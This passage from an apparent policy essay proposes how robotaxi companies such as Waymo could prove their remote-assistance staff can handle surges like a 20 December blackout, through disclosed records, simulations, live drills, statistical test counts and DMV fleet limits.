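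Companies could publish much better evidence from records they probably already have. For each minute of a surge, outsiders need the number of requests, the number of agents answering them and the longest wait, as well as how long each car stood in a traffic lane. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld its stall figures at a state conference on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo released a total of 1,593 stops of "two minutes or more", but that total doesn't show how many lasted three minutes and how many lasted an hour.

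With those records, a company could replay the requests of 20 December in a simulation, first with its present software, fleet and staff, and then with the fleet it plans to have. An independent reviewer should choose some of the scenarios so the company can't prepare only for another power cut. These scenarios might include a flood, an earthquake that cuts the link to half the cars, and a large crowd.

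Simulations won't show how people behave under pressure, so companies also need live drills. Koopman has suggested mock disasters at Waymo's test sites with city officials taking part. Staff could add hundreds of simulated requests to the real queue without telling the agents when to expect them, while keeping other agents free for real cars. At the same time, firefighters could call the hotline and ask for a particular car to be moved. The company should set the pass mark beforehand, such as answering 99% of requests within a minute and getting every car out of an emergency zone within two minutes.

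The number of separate surges a company tests matters more than the number of requests in each one. Requests in the same surge share a queue, so nearly all of them will succeed if it runs smoothly. One good drill therefore isn't enough, even if it involves thousands of requests. To show with 95% confidence that it can handle at least 90% of surges, a company would have to pass 29 varied tests in a row. It could run most of these in simulation and use a few live drills to check that the simulation is realistic.

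The agents' answers need testing too. Companies could add recorded scenes whose correct answers are known to the agents' ordinary work, and count wrong advice to go separately from wrong advice to wait. To show that they wrongly tell a car to go in fewer than one in 1,000 answers, the agents would need to get through about 3,000 test scenes without making that mistake, or about 43 scenes for each of 70 agents. Some of the scenes should arrive during the drills, since people rushing through a backlog are likely to make more mistakes.

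California could act on the results. The Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operating weather when public safety requires it. If a company could handle a blackout with 500 cars in the city but not with 1,000, the DMV could limit it to 500 until it passed the test with a larger fleet.
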